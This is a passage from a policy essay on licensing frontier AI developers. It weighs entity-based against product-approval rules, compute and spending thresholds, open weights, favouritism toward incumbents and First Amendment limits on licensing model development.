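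Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar answer to the concern that developers might divide their spending among subsidiaries. They point out that American banking, labour and bankruptcy law can already treat related companies as one, and they think evasion would be particularly obvious in such a small industry. This is persuasive for subsidiaries, but less so for a customer who rents compute from ten unrelated providers, each of which sees only a tenth of the work.

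Open weights are the hardest problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy and adapt them with far less hardware than the original training required. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models". A licensing authority could require its licensees to get permission before publishing any weights, but it could not recall weights that were already public or stop a foreign developer from publishing.

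Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) made a related criticism of the export controls on Anthropic, arguing that restricting one model would not help because AI capabilities are increasing generally, and that any real solution would need collective action that is not possible now. A licence covering everything a company develops would be broader than a control on one model, but it would still affect only the companies that a government could reach.

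Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think such rules would still be needed because the most advanced companies would face risks that others did not. For the remaining risks, they favour spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination, and they worry about their effect on personal liberty.

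### Regulating the company or the product

Approval regulation makes a developer test a product and obtain permission before selling it, as drug companies do. Carpenter (2024) examined whether this would work for frontier AI and found four areas of weak fit:

- regulators would have trouble defining the product
- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the possible harms
- the risks may spread from one system or user to others
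- several companies may share the work of building and running a system

Entity-based regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, largely avoids the first problem because regulators would not have to decide whether an updated model was a new product. Their illustrative rule would cover a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule would also cover a well-funded start-up before it had any revenue, unlike the registration duty in the RAISE Act.

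The paper gives several examples of how hard it is to count training operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) found the same difficulty in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but its supporters would also need to answer this question.

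Regulating the company also makes sense when its behaviour can change the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where one internal failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A medicine usually does not become riskier because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it. The strictest model they raise as a possibility, without endorsing it, is nuclear power, with site licences, constant inspections and security clearances for staff. They also note that poor vetting of new employees could lead to sabotage of a developer's safety systems, so staff checks may matter as much as checks on shareholders.

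Entity-based regulation does not solve all the problems Carpenter raises. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs it, lawmakers still have to decide which of them to screen. Uncertainty about the harms also makes it harder to decide who is unsuitable. Nevada wanted to keep gangsters out of casinos and had decades of experience of what they did there. Nobody has comparable evidence on which kinds of AI investor or executive lead to disasters.

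Ball worked in the White House science office after co-writing the paper and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has an interest in how governments regulate large developers, though he did not work at OpenAI when he made the proposal.

### Favouritism and protection for incumbents

A vague character test lets officials punish opponents and reward friends. Under A3356, an official who disliked a developer's politics could decide that the developer did not "command the confidence of the community", and the Anthropic dispute shows that such hostility is a real possibility. An official could also overlook concerns about a favoured company's investors.

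Clear rules would reduce this risk. The law could list the offences and associates that count, set a deadline for decisions and require written reasons. An independent tribunal could then review decisions on their merits. Some discretion would remain, because no list can settle whether a particular executive is honest.

Developers would still be subject to official discretion without a licensing law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that the administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks, through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency. A published suitability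 test can still be unfair, but a rejected applicant can cite it when challenging the decision in court.

The danger to competition is harder to remove. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), Mingdong He distinguishes rules that prohibit conduct from rules that license persons, and argues that licensing is justified for medicines but not for frontier AI research. He also cites evidence from the European Union's data-protection law that compliance costs fall as companies get bigger. If AI licensing had the same effect, it would burden new developers more than Google or Meta.

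A high spending threshold would exempt most small companies from screening. However, a challenger would have to pass the test just as it became large enough to compete, while the incumbents already had their licences. Periodic renewal for everyone would make this fairer, as would keeping competitors out of the decision. A3356, by contrast, would give industry members seats on its advisory council.

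A popular 2026 proposal has the same weakness. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the proposal. FINRA registers individual brokers and can bar them, so an AI version might eventually judge people as well as models. If the largest developers controlled the AI body, they could help decide who was fit to compete with them.

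### Free speech and licences to develop models

American developers could argue that requiring a licence to create a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block expression before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein used this argument against export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that the program was speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case never became binding precedent.

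Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to allow a system of government approval for models, even if some speech protection applies, as long as the system has proper procedures and specific rules. They are much less confident that courts would allow secrecy orders for AI research, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

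Their analysis mainly concerns the approval of models, and a character test could be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and the courts to decide promptly. If judges applied that rule to AI, a regulator could not require developers to prove their good character, which New Jersey requires of casino applicants. A test based on "the confidence of the community" would also be risky to defend, because a community can lose confidence in a company over its opinions.

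Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run such a scheme. They also advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build models and when that entitlement begins. The definition would affect a company that was already training a model when the law took effect. Such a company could claim, as Ralls did over its wind farms, that the government was taking away something it already had.

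The speech problem is smallest for hardware, which Mark and Scher say the First Amendment does not cover. A licence to operate 100,000 chips would therefore be easier to defend than a licence to develop a model, as long as officials did not use licensing to punish the operator or its customers for their views.
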